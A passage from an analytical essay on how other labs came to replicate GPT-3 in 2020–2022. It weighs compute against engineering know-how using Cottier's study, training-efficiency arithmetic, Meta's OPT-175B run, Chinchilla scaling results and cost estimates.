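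Lack of chips cannot explain the difference. DeepMind trained Gopher on four of Google's TPU pods, and at LaMDA's speed a single pod would have matched GPT-3's training compute in under two months. PaLM ran on newer TPU v4 chips, and Google may have waited for them before training a model of that size, but it did not need them to match GPT-3.

The two companies had also used this much compute before GPT-3 existed. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing programs published in 2017, as the first systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They are an imperfect comparison because most of their compute went into playing practice games, which many separate chips can do at once without the fast network needed for training a large language model. Google's chatbot model Meena, from January 2020, is a closer comparison because it predicted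 text. Its training took more than a third of GPT-3's compute.

Google therefore had both the chips and people who knew how to train language models. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research software engineer who worked with language models there, told Cottier that labs like Google "clearly had the resources" to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Turc was not sure it would have been a priority.

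Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind began building larger language models soon afterwards for research on AI safety, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". He did not make clear whether the push came from the published paper, the publicity that followed it or what people at DeepMind had heard earlier. DeepMind had already started when the GPT-3 paper came out, which helps to explain how it trained Gopher so soon.

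These are the recollections of two people, and Turc did not claim to know how Google's managers decided. The same records also fit the possibility that Google believed in larger models but preferred another way of building them. It put much of its effort into sparse models such as Switch Transformer and GLaM, and GLaM got better results than GPT-3 with less accelerator time. If Google expected sparse models to do better, it had little reason to copy a dense model like GPT-3.

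Both explanations concern how Google chose to use its chips. Meta's delay also looks like a matter of choice. Its OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, appeared 23 months after the original, but Cottier estimates that the project took only 78 days from start to finished model, so Meta was not working on it for most of that time.

### Doubt about scale as a barrier

Before GPT-3, a company had to decide whether to spend millions of dollars on a single training run without knowing what the model would be able to do. In January 2020, OpenAI published evidence that prediction error falls smoothly as models, training text and compute grow together. But lower prediction error did not guarantee that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would answer questions or translate.

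A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that several groups were building bigger models every few months, with better and better results. It was not yet obvious to everyone that scale was the main reason. The researcher thought GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories towards scale about a year earlier than they would have gone otherwise. Turc disagreed in part, and considered GPT-3 impressive engineering but not a surprise.

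### How early did GPT-3 come?

If most companies doubted that scale was worth the money, GPT-3 should have used more compute than expected from earlier trends. Cottier estimated that it came 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. This is a weighted average of three other estimates.

For the first, Cottier took Epoch AI's data on models published before GPT-3, drew trend lines through their training compute and read off when each line would reach 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Different sets of models gave very different dates:

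| Models in the trend | Months after GPT-3's publication | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning period | 17 | 40% |
| Language models, recent years only | 9 | 20% |
| All models, whole deep learning period | 33 | 20% |
| All models, recent years only | 75 | 10% |
| Unusually large models only | 22 | 10% |

The weighted average is 25 months. But these lines mostly describe typical models, and nobody would expect the largest model of its time to be typical. For the second estimate, Cottier therefore looked for models far above the language trend and found that some had used about ten times as much compute as the line predicted. If that is normal for a record-setting model, GPT-3 was due when the line reached 3 × 10^22 FLOP, in late July 2020. On this reckoning it was only 2 months early. The third estimate, 12 months, comes from the researcher at the AI safety laboratory.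 Cottier gave the three weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The result depends heavily on these weights, which are Cottier's judgement. Someone who trusted only the second estimate would conclude that GPT-3 came almost on time. The 75-month trend line also has a large influence for such a doubtful figure. Cottier left it out when calculating the uncertainty but kept it in the average. Dropping it from the average too would reduce the final estimate to about 9 months. The third estimate measures something slightly different from the others, since the researcher was talking about GPT-3's effect on other laboratories.

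The interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow. Cottier treated 10 months either side of each of the three estimates as a 90% interval. But 10 months is one standard deviation of the four remaining dates in the table, and a 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.64 standard deviations each way. Correcting this widens the final interval to about 1 to 21 months. That still assumes that errors in the three estimates are independent, and Cottier acknowledges that the first two share data. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the interval runs from 3 months late to 24 months early.

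Later data favour the lower part of this range. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, based on three times as many models as the group's previous analysis, finds that the compute used to train the largest AI models published between 2010 and June 2020 grew by a factor of 6.9 a year. At that rate, a developer starting from Meena in January 2020 would have reached GPT-3's compute in a little over six months, about ten weeks after OpenAI published GPT-3. This is weak evidence because it relies on one starting model, and a different one would give a different date, but it agrees with Cottier's second estimate.

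Epoch AI also finds that growth in training compute for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year, most likely around mid-2020, though the date is uncertain by more than a year in either direction. It attributes the slowdown to language models having caught up with the largest AI systems, after starting far below them in compute. On this view, GPT-3 was the point at which someone used as much compute to train a language model as the field was already willing to use on its biggest projects.

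OpenAI's decision to put all of GPT-3's compute into one dense language model was more unusual than the amount of compute. Matching GPT-3 with the methods public in 2021 took more compute than EleutherAI had. But compute alone was not sufficient, since Google had more than enough and still took about 11 months longer than DeepMind to do better than GPT-3.

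## What know-how did a follower need, and how much of it was public?

A developer with a thousand accelerators still needed research insights, such as which model design to use and how much text to train it on. It also needed the engineering skill to keep training running. OpenAI had published most of the insights by the end of May 2020, but very little about the engineering. Followers had to work that out themselves, get it from Nvidia and Microsoft, or hire people who already knew it.

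### The published recipe

GPT-3 involved few new ideas. Brown and colleagues describe their approach as similar to GPT-2's, with a fairly straightforward increase in model size, the amount and variety of text, and the length of training. The table shows how much OpenAI disclosed about each main insight.

| Insight | What OpenAI disclosed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number of layers, the width and the number of attention heads for all eight model sizes | The exact attention pattern |
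| Scaling laws | How error falls with compute, and how batch size and learning rate should change with model size | The best balance between model size and text, which OpenAI did not know either |
| Data mix | The sources, their sizes and shares, and the method of filtering web pages | The text itself, and what was in the two book collections |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and optimizer settings, and how they changed during the run | Very little |

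OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws, by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, gave the reason for building a model as large as GPT-3. It reported that error falls smoothly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by about the same percentage. The GPT-3 paper extended this trend by another two orders of magnitude. The scaling laws paper also suggested that a model's exact depth and width make little difference to its error, so a follower could choose a shape that suited its chips, as AI21 and Inspur did.

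The data mix was harder to copy. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to tell carefully chosen text from raw web pages, and kept mostly the pages it scored highly. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They also removed near-duplicate documents. Another team could repeat these steps but would not get the same text. Two book collections supplied 16% of the text GPT-3 was trained on, and the paper describes them only as "internet-based books corpora".

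GPT-3's training settings were published, so a follower could copy them instead of searching for them with expensive trial runs. The learning rate rose over the first 375 million tokens and then fell to a tenth of its peak over 260 billion. The batch size grew from 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, the values of its parameters after training, so outsiders could use the model only through an online service. OpenAI also kept its training software and most details of its infrastructure private. Brown and colleagues say briefly that they split the model both within matrix multiplications and between layers, and chose its exact shape partly to balance the work among the GPUs. They do not explain how many GPUs shared each layer, how the software scheduled the work or how the team handled failures.

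The paper's list of contributions credits 16 of the 31 authors with work on the training system, which suggests how much effort lay behind those few sentences. Seven implemented the large models and the methods of dividing them, two others developed an early version of those methods, one wrote fast low-level code for the GPUs, and six optimized the clusters. Another author experimented with loss scaling, which keeps very small numbers from disappearing in 2-byte arithmetic. The paper does not report what that author learned, and Meta later had serious trouble with the same technique.

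### Dividing a model among a thousand chips

The hardest engineering problem was dividing the model among the chips so that they did not spend most of their time waiting for one another. Narayanan and colleagues published a detailed solution in April 2021, 11 months after the GPT-3 paper.

Their method starts by splitting each layer among the eight GPUs in a server. They call this tensor parallelism, and it is what DeepMind called model parallelism. A large part of each layer consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple function f between them. If X is the input and A and B are the two matrices, the result is f(XA)B. With two GPUs, the software splits A by columns and B by rows:

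f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each GPU can calculate one of the two terms on its own, and the GPUs communicate only to add the terms. In GPT-3, A has 49,152 columns, so each of eight GPUs would hold 6,144. Attention splits similarly, because its heads work independently and can go to different GPUs. The GPUs have to combine their results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 384 times across GPT-3's 96 layers.

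Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, which exchange data quickly within a server but much more slowly between servers. Splitting a layer too finely also leaves each GPU with small matrices, which it handles inefficiently. Narayanan and colleagues found that tensor parallelism alone works well for models of up to 20 billion parameters on servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s.

A larger model has to span several servers, so the software arranges the servers in a pipeline, as DeepMind did with its pods. For a GPT-3 passage of 2,048 tokens, each stage passes about 25 million numbers, or 50 megabytes, to the next.

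The pipeline must finish all the pieces of a batch before the software updates the parameters. Otherwise a piece might go forward through one version of the model and backward through another. Each stage therefore has some idle time in every batch. Narayanan and colleagues compare it with the working time, which is another way of writing the efficiency formula from the MT-NLG paper:

idle time / working time = (p − 1) / m

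Here p is the number of stages and m is the number of pieces. With 4 stages and 8 pieces, the last stage waits while the first piece goes forward through the other three, and is idle again at the end while the last piece goes back through them. In total it works on 8 pieces and is idle for as long as 3 pieces would take, so the fraction is 3/8, or 37.5%. With 32 pieces it would be 3/32, or about 9%.

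The number of pieces is limited because they all have to come from one batch. Using more pieces also takes more memory under a simple schedule, which stores the intermediate results of every piece until the backward pass begins. Narayanan and colleagues used a schedule that alternates forward and backward work, so each stage stores results for at most p pieces. They also developed a version in which each server holds several short runs of layers instead of one long run. With two runs per server, idle time halves but the servers exchange twice as much data. This version raised training speed by 10% or more.

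The last step is data parallelism, in which copies of the whole pipeline work on different text. This is a simple way to use more chips, but each added copy increases the idle time, as it did for MT-NLG.

A developer has to choose all these numbers together. Suppose a follower uses 1,024 A100s to reproduce GPT-3, training in batches of 1,536 passages with one passage in each piece. If it makes 16 copies of the model, each copy has 64 GPUs and receives 96 passages from each batch. The table shows three ways of dividing one copy among its 64 GPUs.

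| GPUs sharing each layer | Pipeline stages | Idle time / working time | Communication between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 31/96 = 32% | Mostly results passed between stages |
| 8 | 8 | 7/96 = 7% | Mostly results passed between stages |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | The exchanges within every layer |

The second arrangement is the best of the three because it keeps the exchanges within layers inside one server and still has a short pipeline. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination could halve the training speed, even on a fast network, which for a follower would be as bad as losing half its chips. Choosing the right piece size made a further difference of up to 15%.

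With good choices, their software reached 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 3,072 A100s, or 52% of peak speed (about 39% not counting repeated operations). They measured this on a trillion-parameter model, which they did not train to completion but estimated would take about three months to train.

### Who used the open code?

Narayanan and colleagues' method is part of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public software. AI21, EleutherAI and BigScience used both Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Naver adapted Megatron-LM, Meta used its code for tensor parallelism, and Inspur based its method on Nvidia's papers. Google, DeepMind, Huawei and Baidu used their own software, and all four trained at least partly on non-Nvidia chips.

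The tools saved followers much of the work that OpenAI's engineers had done in private, but they were not easy to use. Sid Black of EleutherAI told Cottier that both tools were frustrating and time-consuming to work with and extend, though he was glad to have them and called Megatron-LM "really fast".

A student who had copied GPT-2 told Toby Shevlane that a high-school student could train a model like it with Megatron-LM and enough money. Cottier makes a similar claim about GPT-3 and a later version of Megatron-LM. Meta's experience suggests that this is too optimistic for a model the size of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

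### Meta had the recipe, the code and the chips

Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model had the same number of layers and width as GPT-3, and that the team largely followed GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of instability. The team had 992 80-gigabyte A100s. Cottier counts 11 people in the core team, compared with 25 for GPT-3.

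The team also improved on the public software by combining Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with a Meta tool that spreads the model's parameters and the optimizer's state across the whole cluster, so it did not need a pipeline. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reports a speed of 147 teraFLOP/s per GPU, about 17% more than Nvidia had published for similar hardware. Meta was probably comparing this with the 126 teraFLOP/s that MT-NLG reached on 2,240 GPUs. Meta's speed was only 5% higher than the 140 teraFLOP/s that Nvidia assumed in its projection for GPT-3 itself.

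At this speed, training should have taken about a month. Hugging Face's *OPT*, a description of the model for users, gives roughly 33 days of continuous training. But the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a web page based partly on records that Meta released. That is 63 calendar days, although Susan Zhang, who planned the project, has said it lasted 56. Meta therefore made only 52% to 59% of the progress it would have made in that time without interruptions.

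Hardware failures caused many of the interruptions. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed any that seemed faulty and continued from the last saved copy of the model. They removed more than 100 servers over the two months, although the run needed only 124 at a time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts over 40 interruptions in one two-week period.

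Meta's cluster was probably less reliable than most. At BigScience's failure rate, Meta would have lost between two and five GPUs a week, but it restarted training about 12 times a week because of hardware problems. Meta appears to have rented the machines from Microsoft, since its logbook uses many Azure-specific terms. A typical follower might have had fewer breakdowns, but it would still have needed people on call to handle them.

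### When training goes wrong

Meta's other serious problem was divergence, in which the prediction error shoots up and training stops making progress. This was related to the 2-byte numbers Meta used for the model's parameters. Gradients can be too small for this format, so the software uses loss scaling. It multiplies the error by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. If a number becomes too large, the software lowers the factor.

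Zhang and colleagues noticed that when training diverged, the loss-scaling factor tended to crash to zero and the outputs of the model's last layer grew sharply. They learned to restart with a lower learning rate from a saved copy where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs had begun to shrink.

They tried several other remedies during the run. Limiting the size of each correction more strictly made training more stable. They also switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Moving to a newer version of Megatron-LM kept the outputs smaller and made training faster.

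The GPT-3 paper contains no guidance on any of this, but Meta may have caused some of the trouble itself. Its peak learning rate was twice GPT-3's, and its batches were smaller, at 2 million tokens instead of 3.2 million. Its A100s supported the wider-range 2-byte format that seemed to fix BigScience's instability, but Meta used the older one.

Even Meta's team could not be sure which of its changes had worked, because testing each one at full size would have been far too expensive. This makes engineering know-how hard to publish, even for a developer that wants to share it. Meta tried to do so by releasing its code and a 114-page logbook of the run, and it gave researchers access to the weights on request.

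OPT-175B came close to GPT-3 but probably did not match it. It performed about as well as GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks when the input contained no examples, but did worse when the input included them. Cottier calculated that its accuracy was about 2% lower on average. Cottier at first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication, but later wrote that this judgment was probably wrong.

The training text may explain part of the gap. Meta could not use OpenAI's collection, so it assembled 180 billion tokens from public sources and trained on them about 1.7 times over. OpenAI had about 500 billion tokens to choose from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that better and more varied text is also the main reason Google's PaLM outperformed other models.

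### Skill that moved with people

Engineers and researchers also took knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Geoffrey Irving, for example, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. The GPT-3 paper thanks him for early discussions about scaling up language models, so he knew something of OpenAI's thinking at least three months before the scaling-law paper came out and seven months before the GPT-3 paper.

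Irving probably brought DeepMind more insight than engineering skill. The GPT-3 paper does not list him among the people who built the training system, and OpenAI's software for Nvidia GPUs would have been of limited use on Google's TPUs. DeepMind's own engineers still had to work out how to train Gopher on four TPU pods.

Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, started with much more of both. Its founders included Dario Amodei, who had designed and led the GPT-3 research; Tom Brown, the paper's first author; and Kaplan and McCandlish, who had used scaling laws to help plan the model. Three of the four people named in the GPT-3 paper as carrying out the pre-training experiments (Amodei, Brown and Ben Mann) went to Anthropic.

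In December 2021, Anthropic described a dense model with 52 billion parameters. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that it was trained on 400 billion tokens, which gives

6 × (52 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) ≈ 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 40% of GPT-3's training compute and above the 10^23 FLOP minimum for a GPT-3-like model. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the model took inputs of 8,192 tokens, four times as long as GPT-3's, and attention therefore used a larger share of the compute. Anthropic's rule for the shape of its models implies 64 layers with a width of 8,192. If every layer attended to the whole input, attention would add about a sixth to the estimate, for a total of 1.46 × 10^23 FLOP.

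One reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had a model that matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, when the company was about six months old, but offered no test results. Cottier's list of 13 GPT-3-like models does not include this model.

Anthropic did not need a new idea to build its model. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, describes Anthropic's models as similar to GPT-3, with nothing new in architecture or pre-training. The founders' experience presumably helped them work quickly. But Anthropic evidently had a large cluster as well, so its success does not show what the founders could have built with fewer chips.

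### The insight that OpenAI lacked too

OpenAI's published recipe used compute inefficiently, and followers copied it. Following the scaling-law paper, Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, a very large model, on relatively little text. Gopher, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and OPT-175B were also trained on about 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG was three times the size of GPT-3 but was trained on only 270 billion.

DeepMind tested its March 2022 finding about model size and text by training Chinchilla, a smaller model that used about as much compute as Gopher but performed significantly better. The study includes a formula for predicting a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

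error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by the limited amount of text. For GPT-3, the third term is four times the second, so more text would have helped much more than more parameters.

The table uses this formula to compare GPT-3 with Cottier's 15-billion-parameter equivalent, the model that reaches the same predicted error with the least compute. The last column shows that a model twice that size, trained on about half as much text, needs only slightly more compute, so the exact balance between model size and training text matters little.

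| | GPT-3 | Cheapest equivalent | Larger model, less text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1,170 billion | 640 billion |
| Error from limited size | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Error from limited text | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Total predicted error | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1.23 × 10^23 |

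The smaller model would also have been much easier to engineer. At 16 bytes per parameter, 15 billion parameters take up 240 gigabytes and fit in one server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. A developer could have split each layer across the GPUs in a server and run copies of the model on other servers, without building a pipeline. DeepMind's insight could therefore have reduced the engineering skill needed as well as the compute.

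In exchange, the developer would have needed far more text. The equivalent model that takes the least compute requires more than twice as many tokens as OpenAI had in its whole collection, and over six times as many as Meta had. The 32-billion-parameter version would have been more realistic, especially for a team willing to train on its text more than once.

Cottier cites AlexaTM 20B, an Amazon model with roughly the recommended size and amount of training text, as evidence that the saving would apply to actual tasks as well as to predicted error. The model beat GPT-3 on SuperGLUE and SQuADv2, two sets of language tests, but Cottier did not compare the models more widely.

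No follower could have learned from OpenAI that a smaller model trained on more tokens would make better use of the same compute, because OpenAI had also trained too large a model on too few tokens. Only DeepMind could use this result before March 2022, and by then OPT-175B had been finished for two months. BigScience learned of it while training BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues had planned to use about 341 billion tokens and added 25 billion repeated tokens in response, but it was too late to choose a smaller model.

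## Was compute a larger barrier than know-how in 2021?

The table compares GPT-3 with the rivals described so far. Training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens for every model except LaMDA. This estimate leaves out repeated operations, so it can differ from the developer's figure. The top of LaMDA's range is Google's figure, calculated from chip speed and the length of the run. The bottom applies if that speed includes repeated operations. The last column compares each model's training compute with GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

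| Model | Announced | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the chips | GPT-3's compute reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | V100, number unpublished | 3.15 × 10^23 | Microsoft built the cluster | – |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 2,048 Ascend 910, later 1,024 | probably 5.1 × 10^22 | Huawei and partners | Probably not (16%) |
| HyperCLOVA, 82 billion | May 2021 | 1,024 A100 | 1.5 × 10^23 | Bought from Nvidia | No (47%) |
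| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | August 2021 | over 800 A100 | 3.2 × 10^23 | Rented from Amazon | Yes (102%) |
| MT-NLG | October 2021 | about 3,360 A100 | 8.6 × 10^23 | Nvidia's own | Yes (273%) |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 2,128 GPUs | 2.65 × 10^23 | Unpublished | Nearly (84%) |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 5.0 × 10^23 | Google | Yes (160%) |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | V100s and up to 1,920 Ascend 910 | unknown | Baidu and a state-backed laboratory | Unknown |
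| Anthropic's 52-billion model | December 2021 | unpublished | 1.25 × 10^23 | Unpublished | No (40%) |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 2.7 to 3.55 × 10^23 | Google's own | Roughly (86% to 113%) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 96 A100 | 5.7 × 10^22 | Lent by CoreWeave | No (18%) |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 992 A100 | 3.15 × 10^23 | Apparently rented from Microsoft | Yes (100%) |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 384 A100 | 3.9 × 10^23 | French state grant | Yes (123%) |
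| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 768 A100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Zhipu paid | Yes (99%) |

The date for HyperCLOVA is when Naver announced its largest model, but the compute figure is for the 82-billion-parameter version because Naver published no training record for the larger one. The figure for GLM-130B is based on the 400 billion tokens it had been trained on by July 2022, according to *Compute-intensive models*.

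The same database lists Yuan 1.0, GLM-130B and BLOOM within 4% of one another, at 3.54, 3.55 and 3.66 × 10^23 FLOP, but the methods behind these figures differ. It uses the developer's own figure for Yuan, an average of two methods for GLM-130B and an estimate based on an assumed utilization rate for BLOOM. By the same method, BLOOM took 46% more compute than Yuan.

Of the eight rivals announced in 2021, only Jurassic-1 Jumbo, MT-NLG and Gopher certainly took as much compute to train as GPT-3. AI21 was the only small company among their developers, and it had raised $34.5 million.

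### Why Cottier ranked compute first

In the summary of the 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier names access to compute as the main factor that slowed the development of GPT-3-like models, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the necessary machine learning and engineering expertise. Cottier ranks training text and research insights well below both, because text cost much less than compute or talent and most of the insights became public.

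Cottier found that every developer of a GPT-3-like model needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for computing, which supports the view that compute was the larger barrier. The experience of groups that fell short supports it too, especially that of EleutherAI, which ran out of GPUs. Cottier also counts PanGu-α, whose developers stopped training early, but this is weak evidence because Cottier gave about equal weight to three explanations: the team ran out of time, ran out of money or hit a technical problem it could not fix.

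The evidence that expertise was the second-largest barrier comes mainly from interviews. A researcher who trained language models at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that a university's main problem would be hiring engineers to build the software. The work differs from what PhD students learn, and academia does little to reward it. The same researcher said a team needed enough compute for several attempts, since the first would probably fail. Cottier noted that only laboratories with teams of ten or more people had succeeded, with BLOOM as a possible exception.

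### What the models cost

Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and Meta's copy of it are below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
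| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The second row assumes that a whole project takes two to five times as much compute as its final run, with three as the best guess. Three times $12 million is $36 million, so the $49 million appears to be the mean of a lopsided distribution, in which a few very expensive possibilities pull up the average. The same assumptions give a median of about $41 million.

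The final training run became seven times cheaper in two years, mostly because of better chips. At the speed OpenAI reported, GPT-3 took about 3.5 million V100-hours, so Cottier's $12 million works out at $3.40 an hour. OPT-175B needed about 790,000 A100-hours if it trained for 33 days without a break, and its cost works out at $2.20 an hour. The number of chip-hours fell by a factor of 4.5 and the assumed hourly price by a factor of 1.6.

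Meta's run did not go that smoothly. If Meta held all 992 GPUs for the 56 to 63 days that training took, the run would have cost $2.9 million to $3.2 million at the same hourly price. That is above the top of Cottier's interval but fits within the $6 million for the whole project.

Cottier then compared compute with the other costs of an average project. Total compute cost 16 times as much as labour (90% interval 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as training text (7 to 97). Labour cost about $1.7 million ($380,000 to $3.9 million) and text about $660,000 ($270,000 to $1.3 million). These figures omit some of the cost of know-how, because the labour estimate covers salaries but not benefits or recruitment, and the text estimate is for raw, unfiltered text.

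Cottier's later work gives a much lower ratio of compute cost to staff cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that research and engineering staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, depending on the model. Compute, including electricity, therefore cost between 1 and 2.4 times as much as staff. Excluding employees' equity, the ratio rises to between 2 and 4, which barely overlaps the bottom of the 2022 interval.

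Several changes of method lowered the ratio. Cottier and colleagues included benefits and company shares in pay, which brought the typical figure to $330,000 a year. They priced hardware by the value it loses during training; using cloud rental prices instead gave costs about twice as high on average. They also lowered the allowance for trials to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run. They warn that their pay figures may be unreliable for OpenAI's early years, when its shares were hard to value. Even so, the 16-to-1 ratio no longer looks like good evidence that compute mattered far more than people.

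The cost of a training run also depends on whether the developer already has a cluster. By the method in the 2024 paper, chips lose about 28% of their value in a year. Naver's 1,024 A100s could have performed GPT-3's training operations in 57 days and would have lost about 5% of their value in that time. The servers cost at least $25 million, so the run would have cost about $1.3 million in depreciation, not counting electricity or the network. A company without a cluster had to spend the $25 million first or pay to rent one.

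### How far could skill replace money?

Skill and money are partly interchangeable, because a skilled team wastes less compute. Cottier built a simple model of this:

training compute = (budget / list price per operation) × utilization / (price factor × trials factor)

The price factor is the share of the list rental price that the team pays for its chips. Google Cloud charged customers who committed for a year 0.63 of its list price, and Cottier assumed 0.3 for companies that own their hardware. For A100s, Cottier used a list price of $0.0026 per 10^15 operations at peak speed, or about $2.90 an hour. The trials factor is the project's total compute divided by the compute used in the final run.

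With $1 million, a team could buy 3.85 × 10^23 operations at list price and peak speed, only slightly more than GPT-3 needed. To match GPT-3, it would have to make up for both low utilization and trial runs by getting its chips cheaply. Suppose it owns its hardware, reaches 50% utilization and spends only half of its compute on trials:

3.85 × 10^23 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 2) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Cottier thought only leading laboratories could manage this. With $10 million, a team could rent its chips for a year, reach 30% utilization and spend four fifths of its compute on trials:

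3.85 × 10^24 × 0.3 / (0.63 × 5) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Matching GPT-3 seemed within reach of four people with a combined two years of experience training models with at least a billion parameters. If the same four people had only $1 million, their final training run would have 12% of GPT-3's compute.

Overall, Cottier estimates that only the top three to seven laboratories could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 on about $2 million ($0.5 million to $5 million), while a small experienced team would have needed about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million). Cottier was 70% confident that these conclusions were correct to within a factor of two in money or talent.

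Each dollar goes almost nine times as far in the leading laboratory as in the small team. A factor of 2.5 comes from fewer trials, 2.1 from cheaper hardware and 1.7 from higher utilization. Cottier included the hardware price because the most talented teams tend to work for companies with their own clusters. That is true, but owning a cluster is a form of compute access, which the model should separate from know-how. Without the hardware factor, skill multiplies a budget by about four.

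Well-funded companies may not have had an advantage in utilization. EleutherAI reached 28%, BigScience 32% and the Tsinghua group 32.5%, while OpenAI and Naver reached 20% and Nvidia and Microsoft 27%. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had older chips and EleutherAI's model was easier to divide among GPUs, but it doesn't show that well-funded companies used their chips better. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about efficiency gains in AI, reports that utilization in large training runs varied less than twofold over six years. However, utilization figures usually exclude time lost to breakdowns, which was more than 40% of the total for Meta.

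Inexperience raises compute needs most during preliminary trials. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much compute for preliminary work as for the final run. EleutherAI's preliminary work took only a third of its total compute, which gives a trials factor of 1.5. Stella Biderman called this exceptional, since the group had already trained similar smaller models and probably "got a bit lucky".

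By Cottier's formula, a team with EleutherAI's utilization and trials factor could match GPT-3's compute for about $2.8 million at the one-year rental price. With a trials factor of 5, the same team would need $9.2 million. BigScience's experience suggests the lower figure was possible, because its grant of about €3 million paid for a final run that used more compute than GPT-3's. But BigScience also had help from the engineers who wrote its training software.

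### Skilled people were scarcer than their pay suggests

Comparing what developers paid for compute and people doesn't show how hard either was to get. Amazon rented out A100s at a listed hourly price to anyone with enough money, although a thousand might not have been free at once. There was no such market for people who had trained a model with 100 billion parameters, because in mid-2020 almost all of them worked at OpenAI.

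Cottier acknowledges this problem and gives an example. Ten engineers on $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for a six-month project. If they insist on a contract of one or two years, the cost rises to $1.5 million to $3 million, about as much as the compute for OPT-175B's final run. Even then, a start-up or university might not attract them, since leading laboratories offered more prestige and better resources.

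One of Cottier's forecasts makes skill look like a much larger barrier than the cost ratios do. After DeepMind's Chinchilla result cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by two thirds, Cottier expected about 100 more organisations to build such a model within two years if talent were no obstacle. Cottier lowered the number to 20 after accounting for limited talent. Both numbers are rough guesses, but they imply that a shortage of skilled people would stop four out of five organisations that wanted to build the model and could pay for the compute.

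### Rich companies had both

As far as Cottier could tell, every successful developer was an AI company with more than $10 million or had one as a partner. This is equally consistent with compute or know-how being the main barrier, because a company with that much money can both buy compute and hire engineers, and engineers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips. Google, DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Huawei and Baidu had chips and experienced staff before they started, so their success can't show which was harder to get.

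We can only tell whether compute or know-how was the larger barrier by looking at groups that had one without the other. EleutherAI, BigScience and the Tsinghua group had much of the know-how but no cluster, and the two that found a sponsor for a large enough run matched GPT-3's compute. Groups with compute but little know-how are harder to find. CoreWeave, the clearest example, had GPUs but relied on EleutherAI to learn what large-scale training required. It did not try to build a GPT-3-like model of its own, so we can't tell how far it would have got.

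Governments may also have had the compute but lacked the know-how. France owned a suitable supercomputer but gave time on it to BigScience, and Peng Cheng Laboratory in China worked with Huawei and Baidu. Cottier took this as a sign that state laboratories lacked the necessary people and would have struggled to hire them. But governments may simply have preferred to support existing teams.

### Failures and secret projects are missing

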